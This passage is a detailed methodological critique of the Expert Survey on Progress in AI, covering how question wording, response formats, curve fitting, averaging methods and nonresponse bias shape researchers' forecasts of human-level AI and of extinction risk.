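The job questions look like the main cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. The late date for AI researchers could also come from the word "occupation", if people see a job as more than its tasks. And respondents had just given early dates for truck drivers and salespeople, so simple anchoring on those numbers should have made their FAOL dates earlier.

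### An experiment that would settle it

ESPAI's split ballot changes the definition and the preceding questions together, so it can't separate their effects. Pollsters could separate them by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, one for each combination of definition and preceding questions, and giving everyone the same instruction about disruption.

| | No job questions first | Job questions first |
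|---|---|---|
| **HLMI** | Close to the existing HLMI version (2042 in 2024) | New |
| **FAOL** | New | Close to the existing FAOL version (2098 in 2024) |

If the job questions cause the whole gap, FAOL asked without them should be near 2042, and HLMI asked after them near 2098. If the definitions cause it, the new FAOL group should stay near 2098 and the new HLMI group near 2042. Results in between would show how much each contributes, and having both new groups would also show whether the job questions affect one definition more than the other. Pollsters could also measure the effect of the disruption instruction by giving it to a random half of each group, which makes eight groups.

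AI Impacts could do this with very little extra effort. If it had dropped the job questions for half of the 774 people in the 2023 FAOL group, it would have had two groups of 387. For a share near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between them would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/387), or about 7 percentage points. An effect that moves the date by decades should be easy to see with groups of that size. To address the other two explanations, the survey could end by asking whether respondents had pictured machines in use or machines that someone could build, and whether they had included manual work.

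Grace and colleagues report no such experiment in their papers on the 2016 and 2023 waves. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts still calls the reason for the gap unclear in its 2024 report and says that differences in definitions and questions may be part of it. AI Impacts would be unlikely to write this if it had run the crossed version.

### A third definition

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the definition, because it used two wordings of HLMI. Newly invited researchers were asked about an easier target, 90% of economically relevant tasks, without ESPAI's requirement that machines be cheaper than people. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016, using the old wording, and could match the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys.

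The easier definition may have brought the forecast forward, even though the new wording's date of 2060 is close to the 2016 survey's 2058. Between 2016 and 2019, the aggregate date from 49 recontacted people answering the same question moved from 2062 to 2076. If the whole field's forecasts had moved later by the same 14 years, the old wording would have given about 2072 in 2019, 12 years later than the new wording did. An earlier date under the easier definition is what one would expect if respondents had read it carefully.

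However, a sample of 49 people is weak evidence. The 14-year shift is not statistically significant, and other answers from 2019 make it hard to believe that the field had become so much more cautious. For example, the date for a machine that writes a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The 49 were also not a random subset of the 2016 sample. People with Asian undergraduate degrees, who tend to give earlier dates, made up 14% of those who answered again and 29% of those who didn't. This difference can't explain a shift within the group, but it makes the 2076 date a poor estimate of what the whole field would have said.

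The instruction about disruption may also have changed, since Zhang and colleagues mention it only for the recontacted group. If the new respondents didn't get it, their predicted dates should be somewhat later, which would hide part of the effect of the easier definition.

Giving the old wording to a random half of the newly invited researchers would have avoided this. Comparing the two halves would have measured the effect of the definition, and comparing the old-wording half with the 2016 sample would have measured the change in opinion. Without that split, the 2019 date shouldn't be plotted on the same line as the ESPAI dates, even though Zhang and colleagues use the abbreviation HLMI for both definitions.

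## Fixed years, fixed probabilities and the summary curve: the 2023 data reanalysed

ESPAI asks for forecasts in two formats, so two respondents who read the same definition of HLMI can face different questions about it. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that an event has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the chance that it will happen within each of three given periods. Each respondent gets one format at random and keeps it throughout, which AI Impacts says reduces confusion.

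The waiting times are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for everything else. The 40 was originally a mistake, but Grace and colleagues kept it to keep the survey waves comparable.

### The same beliefs in two formats

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, she would answer 5, 20 and 50 years. To be consistent in the fixed-years format, she would have to answer between 10% and 50% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years, and between 50% and 90% for 40 years.

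Her 5, 20 and 50 are the median answers from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 sample, which Adamczewski tabulated. The fixed-years half gave lower chances than those answers imply.

| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median chance in the fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–50% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 50–90% | 50% |

After curve fitting and averaging, this becomes a 50% chance within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and within 34 years in the fixed-years half. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have announced 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

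This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. It can't have caused the drop, because both waves used both formats. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the longer wait, 34 years, is shorter than the combined wait from the 2022 survey. But the difference makes other polls harder to compare with ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, which may partly explain why their date of 2040 looks early next to ESPAI 2016's 2061.

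The format effect is just as visible in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. Adamczewski's example is the question about when machines could replace retail salespeople. In the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, at least 85% expected a 50% chance of this by 2043. In the half given fixed years, the median chance for 2043 was 50% and a quarter of respondents answered 30% or less, so at most three quarters expected even odds by then. The fixed-years half gave a median chance of 90% for 2073, while more than 85% of the other half named an earlier year for 90%. Retail sales is a familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" can't explain the effect.

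AI Impacts concedes that experts' answers are often inconsistent across question formats and says it uses several formats to mitigate this. It gives the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats equal weight because, as Grace and colleagues write, nobody knows which is more accurate. Using both protects the survey from relying only on the worse one, but it doesn't remove any error the formats share. Equal weighting reflects ignorance about the formats rather than evidence that the truth lies halfway between them. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues go further than many of their critics, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question move the answers this much, even the aggregate answer to any one version may not be an accurate guide.

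### Do the supplied numbers act as anchors?

The FAOL answers count against the simplest anchoring explanation, which is that the dates on the screen attract people's own dates. Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has just seen, and it is an obvious possible explanation because the two halves of the sample see different numbers. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median date for even odds of FAOL was 70 years ahead. The fixed-years half saw 10, 20 and 50 years, all of them sooner, so anchoring should have made its forecasts earlier. Instead they were later, with a median chance of 10% for 50 years ahead, whereas a straight line through the other half's medians (10% at 40 years and 50% at 70) gives about 23%.

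The median chance for 20 years ahead was 2% for FAOL, 30% for HLMI and 50% for retail salespeople, so respondents were clearly reacting to the question, not just treating the three dates as "soon", "later" and "much later" and giving a low, a middling and a high chance each time. For HLMI, the fixed-years chances were lower at 10 years as well, at 10% against roughly 23% on the same straight-line reading. This counts against a third idea, that unsure people drift towards 50%, because that drift would make the fixed-years chances too high for early dates and too low for late ones.

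The fixed-probabilities format could equally be the source of the distortion. Respondents given this format may first name a near date for a 10% chance and then move too little from it, which would make their 50% date too early. They also have to name a date for 90%, even if they would never be that sure of anything in this area.

Some of the gap may come from participants misreading the question rather than from anchors. The chance of HLMI within 20 years includes the chance that it comes within 10, so a person's three fixed-years answers should never fall over time. Yet 196 participants in 2023 gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one question, and seven of them also gave fixed-years answers adding up to 100%, as if they were dividing one certainty among three separate periods. Grace and colleagues deleted these answers. They could not have spotted someone who made the same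 mistake with rising numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 50%, and that person's forecast would come out too late.

Pollsters could test for anchoring by randomly assigning respondents different numbers. One group might give chances for 5, 10 and 20 years ahead and another for 20, 50 and 100. Without anchoring, the two groups' answers for 20 years should agree. A similar test for the other format would ask some people for the 50% date alone and others for all three dates. With about 850 HLMI answers per format in 2023, each group would have had more than 400 people. The accidental 40 years in the HLMI question can't serve as a natural experiment because everyone who forecast HLMI in that format saw it, leaving no comparison group.

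### From three points to a curve

Half of the sample gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities, so combining the two formats requires a full curve for each person.

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the answers. Some people had typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, for instance, and the team subtracted 2023. Then it fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, and the chance that the event has happened within t years is

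F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance equal 1, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. If a respondent's points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the computer looks for the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)².

A curve with two adjustable parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three. The typical fit is acceptable, but Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gives 99.98%. This removes nearly all of the respondent's doubt, raising the odds 777-fold, from 9:1 to thousands to 1.

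The squared errors explain how this can happen. Moving 90% to 99.98% costs (0.0998)², or about 0.01, which is the same as moving 50% to 60%. Adamczewski argues for log loss instead, a measure that penalises false certainty much more heavily. For a stated chance p and a fitted chance q, it is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Log loss is lowest when q equals p. Moving 90% to 99.98% raises it above that minimum by about 26 times as much as moving 50% to 60%. With log loss, the fits no longer ignore one of the three points. Adamczewski also tried what he calls flexible distributions, which pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

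Neither change makes much difference to the average of all the curves, so objections to the gamma distribution do little to discredit the 2047 date. Most of the original fits were close enough, and in the bad examples Adamczewski shows, the large misses are at the 10% or 90% point, never at 50%. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Extrapolation is harder to fix. Half of the people who forecast FAOL gave chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no forecast for any year after 2073. The published date for a 50% chance is 2116, so for that half of the group, everything between 2073 and 2116 comes from the fitted curve. Adamczewski's aggregates barely changed with other families of curves, but any probability distribution over dates has to reach 100% eventually, so none can represent a respondent who thinks some jobs will always need people.

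### Averaging the curves

With one curve per person, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's chances in each year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The headline year is the year when F̄ reaches 50%. Another option is to average the years that respondents gave for each probability, but a few enormous answers would dominate the result. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, although the median was 20. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years, about what four "never" answers would produce.

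Averaging the chances avoids that problem, but a minority can then pull the mean far from the median. Suppose five people give FAOL chances of 1%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 90% by some date. The mean is 31% and the median is 2%. Adamczewski found this pattern in the FAOL curves for 2040 and 2060, when most respondents are close to zero and a minority pulls the mean up. By 2500 the pattern has reversed, with most curves near 100% and the remaining sceptics holding the mean down. If a fifth of respondents are still close to zero in some year, the mean can't get much above 80%, however certain everybody else is. That is why the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843 in his rerun of the published method.

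Adamczewski used the median instead. It starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so the forecast looks more confident. He chose it largely for convenience, because the median chance in each year and the median year for each chance produce the same curve. He believed this was a theorem but hadn't written down a proof. It holds at least for an odd number of steadily rising curves, because more than half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance by 2060 exactly when more than half have a 50% date no later than 2060. The same is true for any other chance and year.

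Whether the median or the mean is better depends partly on the reader's purpose. The median suits someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks. A forecaster may prefer the mean, because the minority that expects automation early could be right, and the median is unaffected by how sure that minority is.

Forecasting researchers also recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds from all n forecasts together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the method with two pairs of forecasts.

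| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The second pair contains a forecast ten times smaller, which barely changes the arithmetic mean. That is a defect if people who write 0.1% have good reasons for such a small number, but not if they are just overconfident. The geometric mean of odds fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the whole result zero, a single 100% makes it one, and a mixture of both leaves it undefined.

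One fix is to cap the extreme answers before averaging, but the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. He finds such capping odd for a survey that specifically asks for people's 10% and 90% dates.

### The combined forecast

Adamczewski then merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single curve for the automation of "all tasks or occupations". More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers until the two questions had equal weight. The other two rows show his rerun of the published method, which gives a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110 instead of the paper's 2116.

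| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

He rates his confidence in each change as very high for displaying the range of individual forecasts, high for the flexible distributions, moderate for the merger and very low for the median. He says the mean is also a reasonable option.

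These ratings matter because Adamczewski's changes affect different parts of the curve. Merging HLMI and FAOL accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. By linear interpolation, the mean of the two published curves is about 47% in 2073, so a merged mean would reach 50% only a few years later than his merged median. The choice between mean and median has much more effect at the ends of the curve. In 2037 the published HLMI curve is at about 31% and the FAOL curve at 10%, so their mean reaches 20% about eleven years before his curve does in 2048. In 2110 the mean is 65%, while his curve has already passed 80%.

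Adamczewski advises against quoting only the year with a 50% chance. His short summary would be that automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Giving two points is good advice because it shows that the forecast is a spread of dates. But both years depend heavily on the switch to the median, the change he has very low confidence in, and the 50% year is less sensitive to it.

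The most useful part of the reanalysis is the range of individual opinion, which he includes in his fuller summary. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%, and automation by 2103 a chance of between 25% and 100%. He left the range that covers 95% of respondents out of his main chart because it would fill almost all of it. In a footnote he accepts that some of this spread comes from the questions, so a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

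AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* described these changes as improvements. Adamczewski also replaced the code. Repeating the old analysis meant running sections of several notebooks by hand in an undocumented order, while the new code is public and has tests. This may do more for the survey's credibility than any of the new curves, since outsiders can now check how much each processing decision affects the results.

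### Which date people quote

The case for merging rests partly on how other people use the results. Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL: six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If those six had each chosen between the two dates by tossing a coin, all of them would have chosen the same one only about 3% of the time. The sample is small and authors copy from one another, but the imbalance is probably real. In the press, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a trade article about the journal version, also has only the HLMI date in its headline.

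Citing only 2047 isn't necessarily cherry-picking, since more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question and most readers want to know about "human-level AI". But a reader who sees only that date can't know that a similar question to the same population produced a date 69 years later. The preprint's abstract gives both dates, so letting those who cite it choose which to report has not worked well.

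Adamczewski argues that one headline number will spread whatever the authors do, so it should reflect both HLMI and FAOL, which he treats as two wordings of one question. He adds that the published curves already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a great deal, so anyone who objects to merging on principle should object to those curves too.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats are used to ask about the same event, with the same definition and instructions, so a correct answer to one would determine the correct answer to the other. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and instructions, and nobody has established how much each difference matters. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither, and nobody could later check whether it was right. The equal weights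 are also a convention. Adding a third wording that produced an even later date would make the merged year later, even if no respondent had changed their mind.

If the two questions mean the same thing, the merged date is a fair compromise, but it still hides that a change of wording moves the answer by decades. A one-sentence summary could give both dates, 2047 when the survey asks about tasks and 2116 when it asks about occupations. That would be hardly longer than Adamczewski's summary, and nobody would first have to decide whether the questions mean the same thing.

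## Who did not answer: the 2022 and 2023 surveys

Better curves only help with the answers a survey receives, and about 83% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2022 did not respond. Still, the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity came from that survey and spread widely in 2023. Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the harms of technology, built a popular talk around it. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in *Time*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the *New York Times*, attributed it to over 700 top academics.

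In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), Mathias Sundin, who writes for the news site Warp News, traced the claim he disputes to a single survey question. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and received 738 responses, some of them partial. Only 162 people answered the question, which was about humans failing to control AI, and 81 of them put the probability at 10% or more. Sundin divided 162 by 4,271, called the result a response rate of 4%, and argued against drawing far-reaching conclusions from it.

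He was right about Harari, since fewer than 700 people answered that question. But his 4% figure combines three reasons an answer might be missing, and only one of them is a serious problem for the survey.

### Why 576 respondents gave no answer

Most of the other 576 respondents probably never saw the question. AI Impacts gave it to a random subset and gave another subset a similar question, which got 149 answers. A fair response rate for one question counts only the people who would have received it. If the software showed it to 22% of those who took part, it would have shown it to 22% of everyone invited, or about 940 people. The response rate would then be 162 out of 940, or 17%, the same as for the whole survey.

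Some respondents may also have skipped the question or quit the survey before reaching it. AI Impacts' results page for 2022 doesn't list how many people saw each question, so this item nonresponse is hard to measure. In 2023, 2,704 of 2,778 respondents answered a broader question about the long-run effects of HLMI, but in 2022 only 559 of 738 did. The other 179 may have quit, or the survey may not have shown them the question.

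The records for 2023 are better. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered some version of one kind of question that mentions extinction, and 95% answered some version of the other. It also calculates a worst case in which the least worried 5% quit before the end and another 5% skipped the question. The true medians would then be the observed 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

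The small number of answers does make the 2022 result imprecise. For 81 out of 162, the margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.25/162) = 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points, so the claim "half" could mean anything from 42% to 58%. But larger groups gave similar answers. In 2022, 48% of those who answered the broader question gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question about losing control in 2023, 661 people answered and 51% gave 10% or more. Harris and Tegmark did pick the more alarming of the two extinction questions (the other had a median of 5%, and differences in wording need separate treatment). Sundin points out that they could also have announced that one researcher in five sees at least a 50% chance of an extremely good outcome. That is a complaint about selective quotation, though, and would apply even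 if everyone had answered.

The remaining part of the 4% objection concerns unit nonresponse, the 3,533 people who sent no answers. Agreement between questions and between waves doesn't address this, because all the answers come from people who chose to take part.

### What a low response rate means

Suppose a share r of the people invited answer a poll. Call the average among those who answer Y_R and the average among those who don't Y_N. The true average for everyone invited is r × Y_R + (1 − r) × Y_N. Subtracting this from Y_R gives the error from reporting the respondents' average as if it were everyone's:

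bias = (1 − r) × (Y_R − Y_N).

Nonresponse bias is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by how much they differ from those who did. A poll can therefore have a 15% response rate and no nonresponse bias if the two groups think alike, or an 80% response rate and a bias of 10 points if they differ by 50.

Pollsters know r but almost never know Y_N, and a low r is a poor warning sign of nonresponse bias. The survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008), analysed 59 studies designed to measure the size of that bias. *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* (Olson, Feng and Witt, 2008) summarises their finding as no direct relationship between response rates and nonresponse bias.

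A survey's response rate doesn't determine whether its sample is biased, which weakens an argument critics make and one AI Impacts makes. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called "lilly", who has run surveys, objected that response rates below about 70% raise concerns and that leading medical journals want at least 60% or 65%. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

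Lilly also made a better argument, that this survey's topic makes bias likely because researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open a survey about its future. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists the salience of the topic among the factors that affect whether people take part. Lilly's evidence that many researchers are unworried was weaker. When Grace asked where Lilly got that view and why that source would be less biased than the survey, Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors.

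### How much bias it would take

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and the widely quoted median of 5% depends on this majority. If fewer than half of all authors, including those who did not answer, would give 5% or more, the true median is below 5%.

With no assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the survey can say almost nothing. If none of them would have given 5% or more, the share among everyone invited is

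0.15 × 57.8% = 8.7%.

If all of them would have, it is

8.7% + 85% = 93.7%.

So the worst-case bounds are about 9% and 94%. The 70% response rate that lilly wanted would narrow them to about 40% and 70%, but only a rate above 86% would guarantee a majority. Hardly any survey of busy professionals reaches that rate, so anyone who rejects ESPAI on the worst case alone has to reject nearly all other surveys of experts too.

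It is more useful to ask how much keener worried researchers would have to be. Suppose that a share π of all authors are worried, and that worried authors are k times as likely to answer as the rest. The odds of finding a worried person among the respondents are then k times the odds among all authors:

s/(1 − s) = k × π/(1 − π),

where s is the share of respondents who are worried. To get from the survey to the population, convert the share to odds, divide by k and convert back. For s = 57.8%, the odds are 0.578/0.422 = 1.37. Dividing by 1.37 gives odds of 1, or 50%.

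So the majority would disappear if worried authors were 1.37 times as likely to answer as the others. At an overall response rate of 15%, 17.3% of the worried authors would have answered and 12.7% of the others. In the bias formula, this corresponds to 48.6% of nonrespondents giving 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of respondents. Researchers would not notice a gap this small by talking to colleagues.

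Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the same kind of reasoning to defend the survey in his reply to lilly. Roughly 40% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more. He said that if worried people were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be 20%. The exact figure is 18%, since dividing the odds of 0.4/0.6 by 3 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a share of 18%.

| How likely worried authors were to answer, relative to the rest | Share of all authors giving 5% or more (57.8% of respondents) | Share of all authors giving 10% or more (40% of respondents) |
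|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 67% | 50% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 40% |
| 1.37 times | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 31% |
| 2 times | 41% | 25% |
| 3 times | 31% | 18% |

Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large and would have been surprised by a twofold one. The survey's invitation was about progress in AI, and in his experience opinions affect behaviour only weakly when the link is so indirect. He expected an effect about as large as the differences between demographic groups, which he put at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

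That guess seems reasonable, but it weakens the 5% median more than it weakens the number he was discussing. If worried authors were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the share of the field giving 5% or more would fall below half. The true median might then be 4% or 2%, depending on how many people gave each small number. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% on a similar question in 2019. The claim that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk is much safer. Even if worried authors were three times as likely to answer, nearly a third of the field would still give 5% or more, and nearly a fifth would give 10% or more.

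The response rate cancels out of these calculations because only the relative willingness of the two groups to answer matters. A high response rate still helps by limiting how different that willingness can be. If half of all authors are worried and 90% of all authors answer, the worried half can be at most 1.25 times as likely to answer as the other half.

### The pollsters' defence

After the 2022 wave, one of the people behind the survey wrote in the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* that the team had no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Someone suggested looking up the demographics of people who hadn't answered. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, did this with her colleagues in 2023, as an earlier team had in 2016. She has since given a fuller defence in the AI Impacts FAQ, though some parts of it are much better than others.

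The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The opening page of the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts has published, also mentions only progress in artificial intelligence. This must have reduced the influence of people's interest in risk on whether they responded. But the emails also named some of the survey's researchers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier waves, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that those waves had received a lot of public attention by 2023. AI Impacts points out that the linked pages don't put risk up front and that expanding from two venues to six in 2023 reduced the share of invitees who might have seen the survey before. But first-time invitees could still have read about the 2022 result in *Time*.

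It is also unclear which way such recognition would bias the results. People who worry about AI may want their view counted, but so may people who were annoyed by the headline. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, before the survey was well known, and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. If recognition had attracted many worried researchers, the median should have risen, unless the rest of the field became less worried at the same time.

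In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, and AI Impacts concludes that recognition probably matters little. Grace says it was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email. More fundamentally, the test should have compared the answers each combination received, because a logo can change who responds without changing how many do. For example, if 80 out of 1,000 people answer a plain invitation and 40 of them are worried, adding MIRI's logo could attract 20 more worried people and repel 20 unworried ones. The response rate would stay at 8%, but the worried share would rise from 50% to 75%.

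In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts argues that if the subject of extinction put people off, more of them would have quit when they came to it. This is some evidence, but quitting halfway is a different decision from ignoring the emailed invitation. Someone who has spent ten minutes on a 16-minute survey and is about to receive $50 has good reasons to finish, whatever they think of the questions.

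The 95% also leaves out people who looked at the questions and answered none. AI Impacts puts them at about 15% of those who looked. They could see three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentions extinction, so AI Impacts calls the possible bias small. Suppose that people who never opened the survey resemble those who did, and that everyone who left would have given less than 5%. The share giving 5% or more would then be 0.85 × 57.8%, or 49%. Most of those who left were probably just busy, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but the majority is small enough that a 15% dropout could remove it.

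**Demographic differences are small or point the other way.** Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't.

| Group | Likelihood of answering, relative to the average | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
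| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Citations had no significant effect on HLMI dates |
| Asia | 84% | HLMI 11 years earlier, and a median extinction risk of 10% instead of 5% |

The row for Asia combines two definitions. The answers come from people who did their undergraduate studies there. The FAQ defines the group behind the 84% the same way, but the paper's appendix describes it as "people in Asia", which would leave out the many who studied there and then moved abroad.

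The table shows that willingness to answer varies more than Christiano assumed. If industry researchers answered at 61% of the average rate, everyone else answered at above the average rate, so the ratio between them is at least 1/0.61, or 1.64. But this only biases the results to the extent that the groups think differently. Suppose that 30% of all authors work in industry. They would then make up 18.3% of respondents. If they were 10 points less likely than others to give 5% or more, their absence would inflate the overall share by

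(0.300 − 0.183) × 10 = 1.2 points.

Lowering the 57.8% figure to 50% would require a 67-point gap in opinion, which is incompatible with equal medians. The women who did not answer affect the result even less, because only about one author in ten is a woman. Asian researchers answered less often and were more worried, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate of risk.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on the 2024 post, wanted the team to correct for such differences by weighting, for example by counting each woman's answer about 1.5 times to make up for the women who did not answer. He expected little change, and the calculations above suggest he was right. But, as with Müller and Bostrom's four groups, weighting can't remove bias within a group, such as when worried women are more willing to answer than other women.

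Grace puts most weight on the answers of people who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who said they had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people can't be responsible for the median, because it would be the same without them.

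This does deal with one worry, which is that AI safety researchers flooded the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. If every one of them gave 5% or more and all of them were struck from the data, the share giving 5% or more would be

(57.8 − 10.3)/(100 − 10.3) = 53%.

The majority survives even this extreme correction.

But the respondents who had thought little still chose to answer, so their answers aren't direct evidence about people who had thought just as little and deleted the email. A mild leaning is enough, since worried people needed to be only 1.37 times as likely to take part, and someone can vaguely sense that AI is dangerous without having thought much about it. The argument also misses researchers who have thought a lot, decided that the risk is nonsense and refuse to take part for that reason. These researchers would already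 be missing from the "a lot" and "a great deal" groups, so removing those groups can't show how their absence affects the results.

Comparing medians can also miss differences between the groups. Many people answer exactly 5%, so two groups can share that median even if 52% of one and 65% of the other give 5% or more. Comparing those shares would detect smaller differences. The preprint has a table of shares by amount of thought, but it can't be right. It shows 71% of those who had thought most giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%, yet another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more.

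On the extinction question, people who had thought more gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues admit this is hard to interpret. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

### People who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", partly because they asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. This kind of refusal biases a survey because the reason for not answering is tied to the opinions the survey measures.

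Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that the survey therefore gets more junior people, who have less email to deal with or are keen to be heard, and that this might make the answers less wise. (She is not the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has also criticised the 2022 headline.)

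The demographic check supports the first half of her guess. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average. It is harder to say whether this matters. Among those who answered, citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI dates, and most demographic factors had little effect on opinions about the outcome. Senior researchers could still give better reasons for the same numbers, but a survey that doesn't collect reasons can't show that.

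Critics of the survey don't always refuse to answer it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part, and his answers are presumably in the data. He told Scientific American that he regretted participating because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

Three people can't show how common each attitude is. In 2024 AI Impacts gave invitees a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Those consequences were advocacy for slowing AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Both sound like the concerns of people who would have given low numbers.

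AI Impacts says that opinion could account for something like 10% of nonresponse, thinks even this unlikely, and says it would have only a small effect. To check, suppose that a share x of everyone invited refused because they consider the risk negligible, and that the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. The true share giving 5% or more is then

57.8% × (1 − x).

If 10% of nonrespondents refused for this reason, x is 8.5% and the share falls to 53%. If two in twelve did, x is 14% and the share is just under half. The twelve who replied weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the real proportion could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. To bring the 2023 share down to half, about 2,500 of the 18,459 people with working addresses would have had to refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. That number seems high for an email that didn't mention risk, but the survey can't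 rule it out.

### The payment pilot

Paying people is the most promising way to find out, because it gives them a reason to answer that has nothing to do with AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly chose two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses, or about 1,000 people. They offered one group $50 and the other nothing. The group offered $50 had a substantially higher response rate, so the team offered $50 to everybody, including the group first offered nothing.

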